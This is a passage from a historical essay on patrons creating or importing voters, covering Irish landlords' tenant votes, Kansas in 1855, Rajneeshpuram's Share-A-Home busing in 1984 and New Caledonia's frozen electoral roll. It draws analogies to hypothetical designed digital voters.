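Ireland held general elections in 1797 and 1802, the years after the two peaks. The Ulster Historical Foundation's *37 Geo. III, c. 47* summarises an Irish act of 1797 that required freeholders to register a year before an election. This wait was little trouble to landlords whose tenants were staying on the land. Some of the 8,199 may have been existing voters who had to register again. Later years' figures may also include such voters, because registrations expired. Still, thousands of small farmers are unlikely to have registered in the same year without someone organising them.

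### What a vote cost

Creating an Irish voter was cheap for the landlord. He had to grant a lease and get the tenant registered, but the tenant went on paying rent, so the landlord got the vote as a by-product of ordinary business. The tenant was like a digital worker whose earnings cover its running costs.

Winning an election was much more expensive, partly because rival landlords had tenants too. Sir Lucius O'Brien put his expenses in Clare in 1768 at £2,000. He received 309 votes, so each cost him about £6.50, more than three years' income from a forty-shilling freehold. In 1805 Lady Downshire, whose family was one of the two most powerful in County Down, reportedly spent £30,000 to defeat Lord Castlereagh, a government minister. Her candidate won with 1,973 votes, which cost about £15 each. Castlereagh, who had expected to spend £40,000, received 1,481.

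Two makers of digital voters could be drawn into spending similar sums to outdo each other. Irish landlords, however, often avoided a full contest. In the six general elections from 1801 to 1820, *County Down elections 1783–1831* counts 37 county contests that went to a poll and 43 that ended before one. Each side could estimate from the register how many tenants the other would bring, so the weaker side may often have decided against paying for a poll it expected to lose. Before the 1802 election, Sir Edward O'Brien avoided a contest in Clare by buying his cousin a seat elsewhere. The Ulster Historical Foundation estimates that this cost about £4,000 and infers that he thought a contest would cost more.

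Even a well-funded landlord could not count on every promised vote. The same study of Down mentions 33 voters whom a man named Brett had canvassed. Seventeen did as he predicted, 13 did not vote, and 3 supported the other side. The sample is tiny, and the 33 may not all have been tenants, but it suggests that control was imperfect long before it collapsed.

### The revolt in Waterford, 1826

The Beresfords, one of Ireland's most powerful Protestant families, had held a seat for County Waterford since the union with Britain in 1801. Lord George Beresford opposed Catholic emancipation, which would let Catholics sit in Parliament. Henry Villiers Stuart, a Protestant landowner who supported emancipation, challenged him in 1826. Thomas Wyse, who largely planned Stuart's campaign, estimated that Beresford began with a lead of more than 600 votes. Wyse proposed to win by persuading tenants to vote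 against their landlords' wishes.

Stuart won by 1,357 votes to 527. If Wyse's estimate was right, the margin moved by more than 1,430 votes, the equivalent of some 715 people changing sides. Wyse had reason to make his victory look dramatic, but the result alone shows that many tenants disobeyed. If the tenants of a landlord who backed Beresford split as the county did, with 72% for Stuart and 28% for Beresford, every hundred voters the landlord had created would have moved the margin 44 votes toward Stuart.

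A little algebra shows what had kept tenants obedient and how they came to rebel. Let *E* be what a tenant would lose if his landlord evicted him, *p* the extra risk of eviction if he disobeys, and *B* the value he places on voting as he wishes. He has reason to obey as long as

*pE* > *B*

The landlord's power was all on the left-hand side of this inequality. He could threaten a tenant with eviction, but he had little influence over what the tenant believed or cared about, so anyone else who could reach the tenant could influence *B*.

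The Catholic Association reached many tenants. Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic lawyer, founded it in Dublin in 1823, and from 1824 anyone could join for a penny a month. By March 1825, Waterford's members had sent £739 to Dublin, equal to about 177,000 monthly payments of a penny. Collecting the money gave the Association a network of local committees, which became election committees in 1826. Wyse thought the collection also gave ordinary people a passion for politics. Priests also campaigned for Stuart. Liberal Protestants helped too, and Heggs, in a thesis on Waterford politics, calls the Protestants' role indispensable.

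Beresford's supporters replied that the tenants had exchanged one master for another. They accused priests of cursing Catholics who would not vote for Stuart and threatening them with hell. Some priests may well have done so, and a devout tenant could have feared hell more than eviction. But the threat could work only on tenants who already believed in hell, and landlords had not chosen their tenants' religion.

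The tenants risked eviction. At an Association meeting that September, speakers reported 500 eviction notices on the Beresford estates. The figure comes from the landlords' opponents and may be too high, but tenants were still writing to the Association for help almost a year after the election. Stuart's supporters set up a relief fund in August 1826, which lowered *E* for anyone thinking of defying a landlord. It came too late to reassure those who had already voted, so for many of them *B* must have been large.

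### Clare in 1828, and the end of the forty-shilling vote

Tenants also rebelled in Louth, Monaghan, Westmeath and Cavan in 1826, though with less planning. Two years later the Association tried the same approach in County Clare, where William Vesey Fitzgerald had to seek re-election after joining the government. Fitzgerald was popular and supported emancipation. According to Clare County Library, two likely challengers refused to stand against him, partly out of friendship. But two organisers visited churches around the county and found the priests and freeholders ready to do whatever the Association asked.

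O'Connell then stood himself. The law let a Catholic stand for Parliament, but to take his seat he had to swear an oath that no practising Catholic could swear. O'Connell beat Fitzgerald by 2,057 votes to 982. The poorer voters had defeated Fitzgerald, who wrote to Robert Peel, the home secretary, that all the gentry and every fifty-pound freeholder had voted for him.

The British government now faced the prospect of similar victories across Ireland. In April 1829 Parliament let Catholics sit as members and raised the county voting qualification from forty shillings to £10. Barr, in *The Irish Reform Act of 1868*, writes that the higher qualification was meant to limit Catholic political power. By Barr's figures, the county electorate fell from some 216,000 to perhaps 37,000, so about five voters in six lost the vote. History Ireland's *History of Parliament latest* reports a fall to a fifth.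 The starting figure is disputed. The historian J. H. Reynolds put the electorate at little more than 100,000 by 1828. *County Down elections 1783–1831* finds his estimate too low, but even if he was right, nearly two-thirds lost the vote.

Parliament had considered a gentler remedy. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, reports a speech in April 1825 for a bill to stop landlords from "multiplying" votes through leases for lives. The speaker stressed that the bill would not take the vote from anyone who already had it. The bill targeted the landlords who manufactured voters, but the 1829 act punished the voters, just after they had shown that they could think for themselves. Hansard also records O'Connell reminding the Commons in 1832 that Catholics owed their emancipation to the forty-shilling freeholders.

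Landlords could also reduce the number of voters by refusing to grant the leases that qualified them. The county electorate recovered to about 60,000 after a further reform in 1832, but Barr notes that landlords then granted fewer leases, partly for political reasons. Famine reduced the electorate further, and only 250 people voted at one election in County Meath shortly before 1850. An act of 1850 added 135,245 voters by giving the county vote to anyone who occupied property with an official rental value of at least £12, whatever kind of lease they had. Landlords could still threaten these voters, but they could no longer decide who had a vote by choosing the form of the lease.

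### Dependence compared with design

The Durham corporation had no obvious hold over its 215 new voters, who mostly lived elsewhere, but it could choose men who already favoured its candidate, and it needed their loyalty for less than a week. Irish landlords needed obedience at every election for decades, from whoever farmed their land. They relied on their tenants' dependence, which worked until a rival organisation gave the tenants a strong enough reason to risk defying them.

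A maker who could reliably design a digital mind's preferences would not need to threaten it. The mind would place no value on voting against its maker, so *B* would be zero. The Irish revolts are therefore weak evidence that designed voters would rebel. They are better evidence about what would happen if the design failed, because the maker might still own the computers the minds ran on. A mind that came to disagree with its maker would then be in the position of a Waterford tenant, and might need someone to offer it another computer before it dared to vote freely.

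A properly secret ballot removes most of the force of a landlord's threat, because he cannot punish a tenant for a vote he cannot see. It would do nothing about a preference designed into a digital mind, because that voter would want the same result even when voting in private.

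## Paying voters to move: Kansas in 1855 and Rajneeshpuram in 1984

Irish landlords made voters out of people who already lived on their estates. Where adults qualify to vote by living in a place, a patron can instead pay supporters to move there. Opponents of slavery tried this in Kansas Territory in the 1850s, and a religious commune tried it in Oregon in 1984. In both cases their rivals also brought in voters, and officials had to decide which newcomers really lived there.

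### A territory that would vote on slavery

The Missouri Compromise, a federal law of 1820, banned slavery in the land that became Kansas. The Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 lifted the ban (House Divided, *1854 Kansas-Nebraska Act*). The act's sponsor, Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois, wanted settlers to decide about slavery for themselves, a principle known as popular sovereignty. Etcheson (2004), in *The Great Principle of Self-Government*, points out that the act gave settlers more power than settlers in earlier territories had. Congress did not have to approve the territory's laws, and the territorial legislature could override the governor's veto.

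Few settlers had arrived, so a few hundred voters might decide the first legislature. Senator William Seward of New York, an opponent of slavery, told southern senators that the North would compete with them for Kansas and hoped that God would favour the side "stronger in numbers as it is in right". The Kansas-Nebraska Act limited the first election to free white men over 21 and required each to be "an actual resident", according to an extract from the publisher Macmillan. The act did not say how long a man had to live in Kansas to qualify.

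### What the Emigrant Aid Company bought

The New England Emigrant Aid Company, first proposed by Eli Thayer of Massachusetts, set out to fill Kansas with "free-state" settlers, who would vote against slavery. Johnson (1932), in *The Emigrant Aid Company in Kansas*, describes the company as a mixture of charity and business. It negotiated cheap fares, sent emigrants west in guided parties, and invested in sawmills and hotels to attract others. The company expected land prices to rise as settlers arrived, which would cover the cost of recruiting free-state voters and earn its shareholders a profit. But the treasurer, Amos Lawrence, who put in many thousands of dollars, never expected the shares to pay out.

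In 1854 Thayer and a colleague announced that the company would raise $5 million and send 20,000 settlers at once. It raised $138,775, less than 3% of that. Johnson estimates that it sent about 450 people in 1854, about 800 the next spring, and probably fewer than 2,000 in all, of whom perhaps a third went home. Encyclopedia.com's *Emigrant Aid Company* puts the total at 1,240.

If 1,300 people stayed and a third of them could vote, as in the territory as a whole, the company spent a little over $300 for each of those voters. That overstates the price of a vote, since the mills and hotels also served settlers who came without the company's help, but it was still a lot of money compared with bringing in men from Missouri for a day.

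### The election of 30 March 1855

Many people in Missouri, a slave state bordering Kansas, believed the company's announcements. One of them, James Hale, argued in a letter that if the North could hire men to vote in Kansas, Missourians had the right to go there and vote without being hired (Connelley, *A Standard History of Kansas and Kansans*, 1918). A pro-slavery newspaper warned that several hundred "purchased voters" were on their way up the Missouri River.

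Before the territory's first legislative election, secret societies in Missouri organised companies of men and sent them with tents and guns to almost every district. Those who went to the Burr Oak precinct crossed the river on a free ferry and got free food and liquor, according to a congressional committee's report in *A Political Text-Book for 1860*. The committee compared the votes with a census from February and estimated how many were legal. Cutler's *History of the State of Kansas* prints the committee's figures for each precinct.

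| Precinct | Eligible voters in the census | Votes cast | Legal votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence | 369 | 1,034 | 232 |
| Leavenworth | 385 | 964 | 150 |
| Marysville | 24 | 328 | 7 |
| Pawnee | 36 | 75 | 75 |
| Whole territory | 2,905 | 6,307 | 1,410 |

The committee classed 4,908 votes as illegal, more than three-quarters of the total. Hale admitted casting two of them. He wrote that the crowd around the polling cabin in Lawrence was so dense that some men had to leave over the roof after voting. He also wrote that one planter claimed to have voted 144 times. Hale was writing 55 years later, and the planter may have been boasting, but other witnesses also described repeat voting.

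The Missourians also kept legal voters away. According to Cutler, Samuel Jones, later the county's sheriff, gave two election judges at Bloomington five minutes to resign or die. Fewer than half of the men in the census cast a legal vote.

Alexander Stephens, a congressman from Georgia, denied that any of this had affected the result. In his *Speech of Hon. Alexander H. Stephens, of Georgia, on the Report*, he pointed out that the census had found 652 more residents from the South than from the North, and that many northerners had voted for pro-slavery candidates. He also said there was no proof that large numbers of Missourians had voted, a claim that is hard to believe given Hale's letter and the Marysville figures.

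The argument from the census is better, but it relies on settlers' origins to predict their votes. Johnson (1937), in *The Emigrant Aid Company in the Kansas Conflict*, argues that the Missourians who first staked claims in Kansas mostly wanted land and cared very little about slavery. The precinct returns also suggest the opposite conclusion. They total 5,427 votes for pro-slavery candidates and 791 for free-state ones. If nearly all the illegal votes were pro-slavery, only about 520 legal votes were pro-slavery, so the free-state side led among legal voters who took part. Many other legal voters stayed home, some out of fear, and nobody can know how they would have voted.

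The pro-slavery side also lost some supporters by bringing in outsiders. The committee found that pro-slavery residents in one district resented the interference so much that some of them changed sides.

### Where did a settler live?

Governor Andrew Reeder had announced that a voter must "dwell here" when he offered his vote. According to Civil War on the Western Border's *The Contested Election of 1855*, a pro-slavery broadside replied that the law set no minimum length of residence, so a man's presence on election day was all the proof he needed. One group of Missourians objected to swearing that they were "actual residents", and some said they had claims to land. One man had cut some poles and laid them in a square, and said this gave him a claim.

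Other cases were harder to judge. William Richardson, whom the pro-slavery side elected to the upper house, had a farm in Missouri where his wife and daughter lived. He spent most of each week at his sawmill in Kansas and generally went home on Saturday night. Etcheson notes that the census missed some settlers who had claims in Kansas but spent the winter in Missouri. It also missed people who arrived in March. Pawnee had 75 legal votes from a district where the census had found only 36 voters.

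Some free-state voters were not established residents either. Charles Robinson, an agent of the Emigrant Aid Company, led a party of nearly 200 men, women and children out of Boston on 13 March, hoping to reach Kansas before the election, and they arrived in time. A free-state letter of the time, reprinted by Connelley, says that between 75 and 100 newly arrived easterners voted in Lawrence. Local free-state men tried to stop them, because the Missourians were using the easterners' votes to justify their own. Stephens cited a free-state candidate's testimony of at least fifty such votes.

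One Missourian, asked whether he thought he had a right to vote in Kansas, answered that he had as much right as a man from Massachusetts. On election day the two could look much alike. The main difference was that most of the easterners had come to stay and would live under the laws they were voting for, while most of the Missourians left that day or the next. But an election judge could not tell who would stay, and some of the easterners soon went home too. The settler Isaac Goodnow recalled that two-thirds of the party he came with gave up. Etcheson also describes a group of Pennsylvanians who voted and then left. The historian Kenneth Winkle, whom Etcheson cites, found that so many Americans moved in these years that a stated intention to settle often became enough to qualify someone to vote.

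### Two governments and a free-state majority

The new legislature soon made it easier for its supporters to vote. Under its rules, a man of the right age who was in Kansas on election day and paid a one-dollar tax could vote as an inhabitant. The committee complained in its report, printed in *A Political Text-Book for 1860*, that such a man could have breakfast in Missouri, vote in Kansas, and be back for supper. A voter who was challenged also had to swear to support the law on returning fugitive slaves, which many free-state men could not do in good conscience. The legislature gave itself or its appointees control of every public office until after the general election of October 1857.

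Free-state settlers refused to recognise this government and formed their own. A convention at Topeka wrote a state constitution in the autumn of 1855, and free-state voters then elected Robinson governor. The territorial authorities arrested him for treason. In May 1856 a posse under Sheriff Jones destroyed the Free State Hotel in Lawrence, on which the Emigrant Aid Company had spent about $20,000, a seventh of all the money it raised. A few days later the abolitionist John Brown and his followers killed five pro-slavery settlers. Watts (1995), in *How Bloody Was Bleeding Kansas?*, notes that reporters from both North and South often exaggerated the violence. The Kansas Historical Society estimates that about 56 people died in conflicts over slavery between 1854 and 1861.

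Disputes over residence continued. In a letter that House Divided preserves, free-state leaders complained to the governor that thousands of non-residents had registered for an election to a constitutional convention, and that there was too little time to prove where they lived. But the free-state population was growing quickly. Free-state candidates won the territorial legislature in October 1857, after the governor threw out many fraudulent returns. That December, Cutler writes, a free-state convention represented 15,000 legal voters, five times as many as the whole territory had in early 1855. Voters rejected a pro-slavery constitution in 1858, and Kansas became a free state on 29 January 1861, soon after southern senators began leaving Congress.

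Most of this majority came without the company's help. According to Etcheson, New Englanders made up 4.3% of the population in 1855, while almost a third came from the mid-Atlantic states and the "Old Northwest" around the Great Lakes. By 1860 Kansas had about 107,000 people, so even 2,000 company settlers would have been less than 2% of the population. Johnson calls the emigrant aid movement "at best a minor factor" in settling Kansas and thinks the territory would probably have become a free state anyway.

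The company's money had more effect through organisation. The company largely created Lawrence, the centre of the free-state movement, and Johnson estimates that it supplied about half the mills that settlers could use. Its directors bought rifles and sent them west through company channels. The state's first governor, one of its first two senators and its first congressman had all been company agents.

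The company's publicity may have affected the election of 1855 more than its settlers did. Johnson has little doubt that the publicity helped to rouse the Missourians, who were reacting to the prospect of 20,000 settlers, a number that never arrived. A false or boastful announcement could start a race between makers of digital voters in the same way, because a rival who waited to count the voters might be too late to respond.

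### A commune and a county

In 1981, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh began building a commune, Rajneeshpuram, on a ranch in Oregon. Most of the followers were middle or upper class, and the commune had plenty of money. Starting in 1982, dozens of them moved into the nearby town of Antelope. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, they soon outnumbered the original residents, took control of the council and renamed the town Rajneesh.

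After a setback in their fight to make Rajneeshpuram a legally recognised city, the commune's leaders decided to win control of the Wasco County Court, the three-member board that governed the county. This was difficult because the commune had only about 1,700 residents, according to AP's *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984), while the county had about 12,000 registered voters, according to the history site Offbeat Oregon.

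In September 1984 the commune announced a programme called Share-A-Home and began busing in homeless people from cities across the United States. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble*, a hostile account from 1985, says the programme offered free transport, room and board, with no duty to work and a free ticket home for anyone who did not settle in. The commune presented this as charity. The programme reportedly cost more than $1 million, and the number of recruits peaked at around 3,500 in mid-October. The commune delivered more than 3,000 voter registration cards to the county, so each card cost over $300.

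Even 3,000 recruits might not have been enough. If all 1,700 residents were eligible, they and the recruits would have had 4,700 votes. There were some 12,000 other voters, so the commune could have won only if fewer than about 40% of them turned out or if they split their votes between rival candidates.

### Control over the recruits

The recruits had not come because they agreed with Rajneesh, so their loyalty was doubtful. Many free-state emigrants, by contrast, had gone to Kansas partly because they opposed slavery. The Oregon commune had to persuade or pressure its recruits after they arrived.

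It had some means of doing so, because the recruits depended on it for food, shelter and a way home. A reporter heard a loudspeaker announcement at dinner that adult American citizens could register to vote. Some recruits said the commune withheld food, clothing and bedding from people who refused, and one said he was kicked and beaten in his tent. These reports come mainly from people who left, and others may have been glad to have food and shelter. But relations were bad enough that 225 recruits crowded into a bus depot in the town of Madras after an angry meeting on 21 September. The next day the commune stopped promising new arrivals a ticket home.

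A recruit who disobeyed risked losing his home, as an Irish tenant did, but unlike the tenant he would have voted in secret. If 3,000 recruits had voted and 30% of them had voted for the other side, the commune would have had a net gain of only 1,200 votes.

### The poisonings

Some of the commune's leaders, including Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, planned to reduce the opposition vote by making local people too ill to go to the polls, according to Pacific University. As a trial, they put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, the county's largest city. More than 700 people fell ill and about 45 went to hospital. Nobody died, and several months passed before the public learned who was responsible.

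Bringing in friendly voters and poisoning hostile ones seem to have been parts of one plan from early on. Redmond Spokesman's *Offbeat Oregon Part 3* presents the poisoning as a fallback after the state stopped the registration plan, but the dates in The New Republic's account make this unlikely. The first large outbreak began on 10 September, only days after Share-A-Home was announced and a month before officials halted registration. In late August, two of the county board's three members had already become seriously ill after drinking water at Rajneeshpuram.

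### Stopping registration

According to AP, a group of the commune's opponents led by Joanne Boies also planned to add voters, by having several thousand people from other parts of Oregon register in Wasco County at the last minute. State officials warned that this was illegal. James Hale had gone to Lawrence for much the same reason.

On 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, halted voter registration, citing a probability of fraud. Norma Paulus, Oregon's secretary of state, then required an individual hearing for everyone who tried to register from that date. Applicants had to be adult citizens who had lived in Oregon for 20 days before the election. According to the Oregon Daily Emerald (1984), the most controversial question was whether the applicant intended to stay in Wasco County after the election. Hearing officers would make recommendations to the clerk, who would decide.

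The hearings applied to both sides. The Oregon Daily Emerald reported that only 19 of the first 174 people to receive notices lived in Rajneeshpuram. About 200 people came to the first hearing, on 23 October, and officials accepted 14 of them. Nobody from the commune came to the second. By then its leaders had stopped bringing in recruits, and its only declared candidate had withdrawn.

On election day, 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, but almost none of them voted in the county, state or federal contests. It is unclear how many were recruits. Even if all 249 were, fewer than one in twelve of the cards the commune had delivered led to a vote.

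### The civil-liberties objection

The measures worked, but they restricted voting for people who had done nothing wrong. The halt covered the whole county, so a nurse who had just moved to The Dalles for a job would also have needed a hearing. New voters had to prove an intention that officials normally took on trust, and the immediate reason was that officials expected thousands of newcomers to vote for an unpopular religious group. In 1965 the US Supreme Court had ruled in *Carrington v. Rash* that a state may not keep a group of residents from voting because of how they might vote. It also said that states may use reasonable tests to check that people live there. Wasco County's hearings were arguably a reasonable test of residence, but they arguably also kept a group from voting because of how its members might vote.

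Homeless people were also especially likely to fail such a test. Someone with a lease, a job or a child at a local school had evidence that they meant to stay, while many of the recruits had little to offer except their word. For a man who had slept on the streets for years, Rajneeshpuram might have been the only home he had. A rule that counted his poverty and recent arrival against him would have excluded the kind of person often neglected in elections.

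Officials had reasons for acting as they did: evidence of organised attempts by two sides to pack the rolls, an election in less than four weeks, and a law that Archives West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records* describes as lenient. They could hardly impose a long qualifying period like the one in the Durham Act, since the Supreme Court had struck down Tennessee's one-year residence rule in 1972. The commune also wanted officials to police registration, at least by its opponents. Its city's attorney complained to Paulus that people were encouraging fraudulent registration and asked her to enforce the law (Sangeet, 1984, *Letter to Norma Paulus alleging unfair voting practices at Rajneeshpuram*).

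An individual hearing was fairer than a ban on everyone from the commune, because it gave each person a chance to be believed. The blanket halt is harder to defend, because officials could have accepted every application provisionally, set disputed ballots aside and investigated only if those ballots might have changed the result. That would have given officials more time to check and let legitimate newcomers vote. But with 3,000 disputed ballots in a county of 12,000 voters, the result might have remained in doubt for months.

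### What an interview can't find out

Almost all the recruits had left Rajneeshpuram by the end of 1984. The commune had little use for them once they could not vote, and it had been sending people away in large numbers. Their leaving therefore does not show that they never meant to stay, or that officials were right to doubt them. A recruit could have truthfully told a hearing officer that he hoped to live there for years. But Sheela mainly determined whether he could stay, and no one was asking about her intentions.

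A better test for a planted resident would therefore also look at the patron. Officials could ask who paid for the move, whether the offer of housing continued after the election, and whether a person who refused to register would keep their bed. By asking these questions, officials could have identified the problem at Rajneeshpuram without assuming anything about homeless people. The answers would not settle what to do, since a recruit whose patron has bad motives may still live in the county and have interests there.

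Interviewing digital minds about their intentions would be almost useless, because a maker could give a mind a sincere wish to live in Wisconsin, and the mind would pass an honest test. Physical presence would mean little too, because the maker could move the program to a data centre in another state within minutes. Officials might do better to check who controlled the computers and whether that party had a binding obligation to keep the mind running in the state after the vote.

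### What happened to the recruits

A campaign that pays for people to move can leave them stranded when it no longer needs them. In Oregon, the commune left hundreds of people in Portland, Madras, The Dalles and Bend. The Salvation Army, which had no part in the plan, said it spent more than $100,000 on housing, food and tickets home for them, about a tenth of the reported cost of Share-A-Home.

The Emigrant Aid Company treated its settlers better, and many of them shared its aims. But people who had read its publicity arrived expecting comfortable towns and plenty of well-paid work, and found neither. Those who stayed lived through raids that the company's boasts had helped to provoke, while most of its shareholders were safe in the East.

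Recruits in both places could at least leave. Those from Rajneeshpuram walked into a bus depot in Madras and asked for help. A digital mind whose maker stopped paying for its computer would not have that chance, unless the law had already made someone responsible for keeping it running.

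## New Caledonia: state-backed settlement and a frozen electoral roll

A national government can move voters on a larger scale than private bodies such as the Emigrant Aid Company and the Rajneeshpuram commune, because it has more money and controls migration, public jobs and often the electoral rules. In 1972 a French prime minister recommended using immigration to contain indigenous nationalism in New Caledonia, a French territory in the south-west Pacific. France later agreed to keep recent arrivals off the roll for the territory's own elections.

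### The Kanaks, the nickel boom and Messmer's letter

France annexed New Caledonia in 1853, shipped convicts there until 1897 and forced much of the indigenous Melanesian population, the Kanaks, onto reserves. Kanaks became French citizens in 1946. By 1957, all Kanak adults could vote, and Kanaks made up about half the population.

The territory has some of the world's largest nickel deposits. During a nickel boom in the late 1960s and early 1970s, workers arrived from mainland France and from French Pacific islands such as Wallis, Futuna and Tahiti. Between 1968 and 1972 the population grew by 25% and the number of wage earners by 64%.

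In July 1972 Prime Minister Pierre Messmer wrote to the minister responsible for overseas territories that New Caledonia was a settlement colony, and probably the last non-independent tropical territory to which a developed country could send its own citizens. He thought only a world war or Kanak nationalism could threaten the French presence. He recommended "massive immigration" from mainland France and overseas departments such as Réunion to improve the numerical balance between the communities. In the long term, he wrote, France would avoid nationalist demands only if people from outside the Pacific became a majority.

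| Census | Population | Kanak share | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 68,480 | 51% | 37% |
| 1969 | 100,579 | 46% | 41% |
| 1976 | 133,233 | 42% | 38% |
| 1989 | 164,173 | 45% | 34% |
| 2019 | 271,407 | 41% | 24% |

Messmer's letter is unusually clear evidence of intent, but it probably caused little of this change. The Kanak share had already fallen by five points before 1969. If the rest of the population had grown only as fast as the Kanak population between 1969 and 1976, the territory would have had about 12,200 fewer people in 1976, and the Kanak share would have stayed at 46%. Most of those extra people had probably arrived before he wrote it, since growth slowed sharply when the boom ended. The European share fell, and people of Pacific origin were still a majority in 1976.

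Broader state policy mattered more. France had brought in the first settlers and encouraged immigration before 1972, and it controlled much of the nickel industry's development. But companies would have recruited workers during a boom anyway, and French citizens were free to move there without a government plan. Nobody can say with confidence how many of the 12,200 came because of policy.

Migrants had the same political effect whatever their reasons for coming. A welder who came from Wallis for the wages and a settler whom the government had sent to outnumber the Kanaks could both vote, and both tended to favour staying French.

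### The bargain of 1998

Conflict over independence killed dozens of people in the 1980s. In 1987 France held a referendum open to anyone with three years' residence. The main pro-independence alliance, the FLNKS, boycotted it, and 98% of those who voted chose to stay French. Leaders of both camps made peace in 1988 and agreed to postpone a decision.

They and the French government signed the Nouméa Accord on 5 May 1998. It created a New Caledonian citizenship, transferred powers from Paris in stages and provided for up to three referendums on independence. Chauchat (2022), in *L'avenir institutionnel de la Nouvelle-Calédonie*, quotes the accord's closing promise, in which the state recognises New Caledonia's vocation to become fully emancipated at the end of the process.

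The accord also restricted who could vote. Brouard (2024), in *L’impact de la modification du corps électoral provincial en Nouvelle-Calédonie*, describes three separate rolls:

- The general roll is for French presidential, parliamentary, municipal and European elections. Newcomers from the mainland can join it.
- The provincial roll is for the three provincial assemblies, some of whose members also form the territory's Congress. It required ten years' residence or a parent who qualified.
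- The referendum roll was for the votes on independence. It generally required twenty years' residence, but also admitted many people because they were born in the territory. Officials enrolled Kanaks with customary civil status, a separate legal status for family and property matters, automatically.

The ten-year rule had two readings. Under the "sliding" reading, which France's Constitutional Council adopted in 1999, a nurse who arrived in January 1999 could vote in provincial elections from 2009. Under the "frozen" reading, only people already in the territory by the November 1998 referendum could ever qualify through ten years' residence. The nurse would never qualify, and neither would her children.

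### Why the European Court accepted ten years

Bruno Py, a law lecturer, took a university post in Nouméa, the capital, in 1995. The job required him to live in the territory, but officials refused to put him on the provincial roll in 1999 because he had lived there for less than ten years. He argued that this violated the right to free elections under the European Convention on Human Rights.

In *Case of Py v. France* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights first considered whether that right covered the New Caledonian Congress. France argued that Congress had too few powers to count as a legislature. The judges disagreed because Congress could pass laws on matters such as tax and employment, and had a decisive role in making them.

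They then accepted that the rule had a legitimate aim. France wanted the results to reflect the will of the people concerned, without mass voting by recent arrivals with weak ties to the territory. Py might have had real ties, but the law had to set a general rule, and he had since returned to the mainland.

The ten-year wait was harder to defend. The European Commission of Human Rights had earlier accepted a four-year wait for a regional election in northern Italy. Ten years was as long as two terms of Congress, and Py had been subject throughout to local laws that could carry prison sentences of up to ten years. The court said that the requirement "might appear disproportionate".

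All seven judges found no violation, because a clause lets the Convention apply to overseas territories with due regard to "local requirements". To rely on this clause, France needed positive and conclusive proof of a compelling need. The court found that proof in New Caledonia's history. The rule had helped to calm a bloody conflict, and it belonged to a provisional system leading to self-determination.

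The court drew support from a 2002 opinion of the United Nations Human Rights Committee, which had upheld the residence rules for the referendums. But the committee had called those rules reasonable only if France applied them "strictly and solely" to votes on self-determination. The court stretched that reasoning to cover provincial elections, which are only partly about self-determination because the winners negotiate the territory's future but also set taxes.

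France had also assured the judges that the rule excluded only 7.5% of the electorate, and that most of those excluded did not mean to stay. Two other residents who intervened in the case had lived in New Caledonia since 1991 and planned to retire there. By then they had completed their ten years. Under a sliding rule, settled newcomers like them eventually got the vote. But the secretary of an association of excluded voters told RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, that the judgment left open the possibility of freezing the electorate.

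### The freeze of 2007

France amended its constitution in February 2007 to adopt the frozen reading, which pro-independence leaders said they had agreed to in 1998. Nicolas Metzdorf (2024), in *Document faisant état de l’avancement des travaux du rapporteur*, objects that the change had no local consensus. Metzdorf is a loyalist (an opponent of independence) who represents New Caledonia in the French National Assembly.

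The number of people on the general roll who could not vote in provincial elections rose from 8,338 in 1999 to 18,208 in 2009 and 42,596 in 2023. Their share of the roll rose from 7.46% in 1999 to 19.28% in 2023, according to *Intégration des natifs au corps électoral provincial de Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), the French Senate's summary of a later reform.

Brouard thinks such figures exaggerate the problem, because many people stay on the general roll after leaving the territory. The roll had 213,047 names in 2020, while the 2019 census counted 201,618 French residents aged 17 or over. He instead subtracts the 169,552 people on the provincial roll in 2019 from the 197,498 adult French residents, which gives about 28,000 excluded residents, or 14% of those adults.

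The true number may be higher than the 28,000 he calls a maximum. He says people who go to the mainland to work or study avoid changing their registration for fear of losing their vote. If the provincial roll includes many of them, fewer of its 169,552 voters were living in the territory, and more residents had no vote.

### Three votes on independence

| Referendum | For independence | Against | Turnout |
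|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 81.0% |
| 4 October 2020 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 85.7% |
| 12 December 2021 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 43.9% |

The third result is not comparable with the other two because pro-independence parties called for a boycott. Covid-19 had spread through the territory that autumn, and the parties had asked France to postpone the vote because many Kanak families were in mourning. France refused. Loyalists regard the process as complete after three votes against independence, while the FLNKS does not accept that the third vote settled anything.

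Independence did not win a majority under the restricted roll, even in 2020. Brouard estimates that the referendum rules left out about 17,000 adult residents, or 9%. Most of them would probably have voted to stay French, so letting them vote would have widened the margin against independence.

Earlier migration may have mattered more. The roll guarded against new settlement, but people who had come during the nickel boom and stayed could vote, and so could most of their children. The boom had added 12,200 residents, more than the 2020 margin of just under 10,000 votes. These families may have decided the result, although nobody knows how many stayed or how they voted.

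### The attempt to open the roll, and the riots

In January 2024 the French government proposed a constitutional amendment to let anyone on the general roll vote in provincial elections if they were born in New Caledonia or had lived there for ten years. The territory's statistics institute estimated that this would add nearly 26,000 provincial voters, 12,441 of them born there. Many Kanaks feared that the change would dilute their vote.

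The Senate passed the bill on 2 April. Riots broke out around Nouméa on 13 May, while the National Assembly was debating the bill, and the Assembly passed it the next day. Decloitre (2025) reports that 14 people died and that the damage exceeded €2 billion. The amendment still needed approval from a joint session of both houses, which President Emmanuel Macron never called.

The bill triggered the violence, but poverty and older grievances also contributed. Brouard argues that both camps and the government had confused names on an electoral roll with people living in the territory. This confusion made the injustice to newcomers look larger and increased Kanaks' fear of being outvoted.

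Negotiators signed a broader agreement at Bougival, near Paris, on 12 July 2025. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within France, with its own nationality and wider powers. It would also have partly opened the provincial roll for the next election and admitted people with ten years' residence from the election after that. The FLNKS rejected it within weeks, saying its negotiators had no mandate to sign. In September the Constitutional Council upheld the frozen roll, because parliament had knowingly written an exception to equal suffrage into the constitution. The Council added that the growing number of excluded voters could justify a review.

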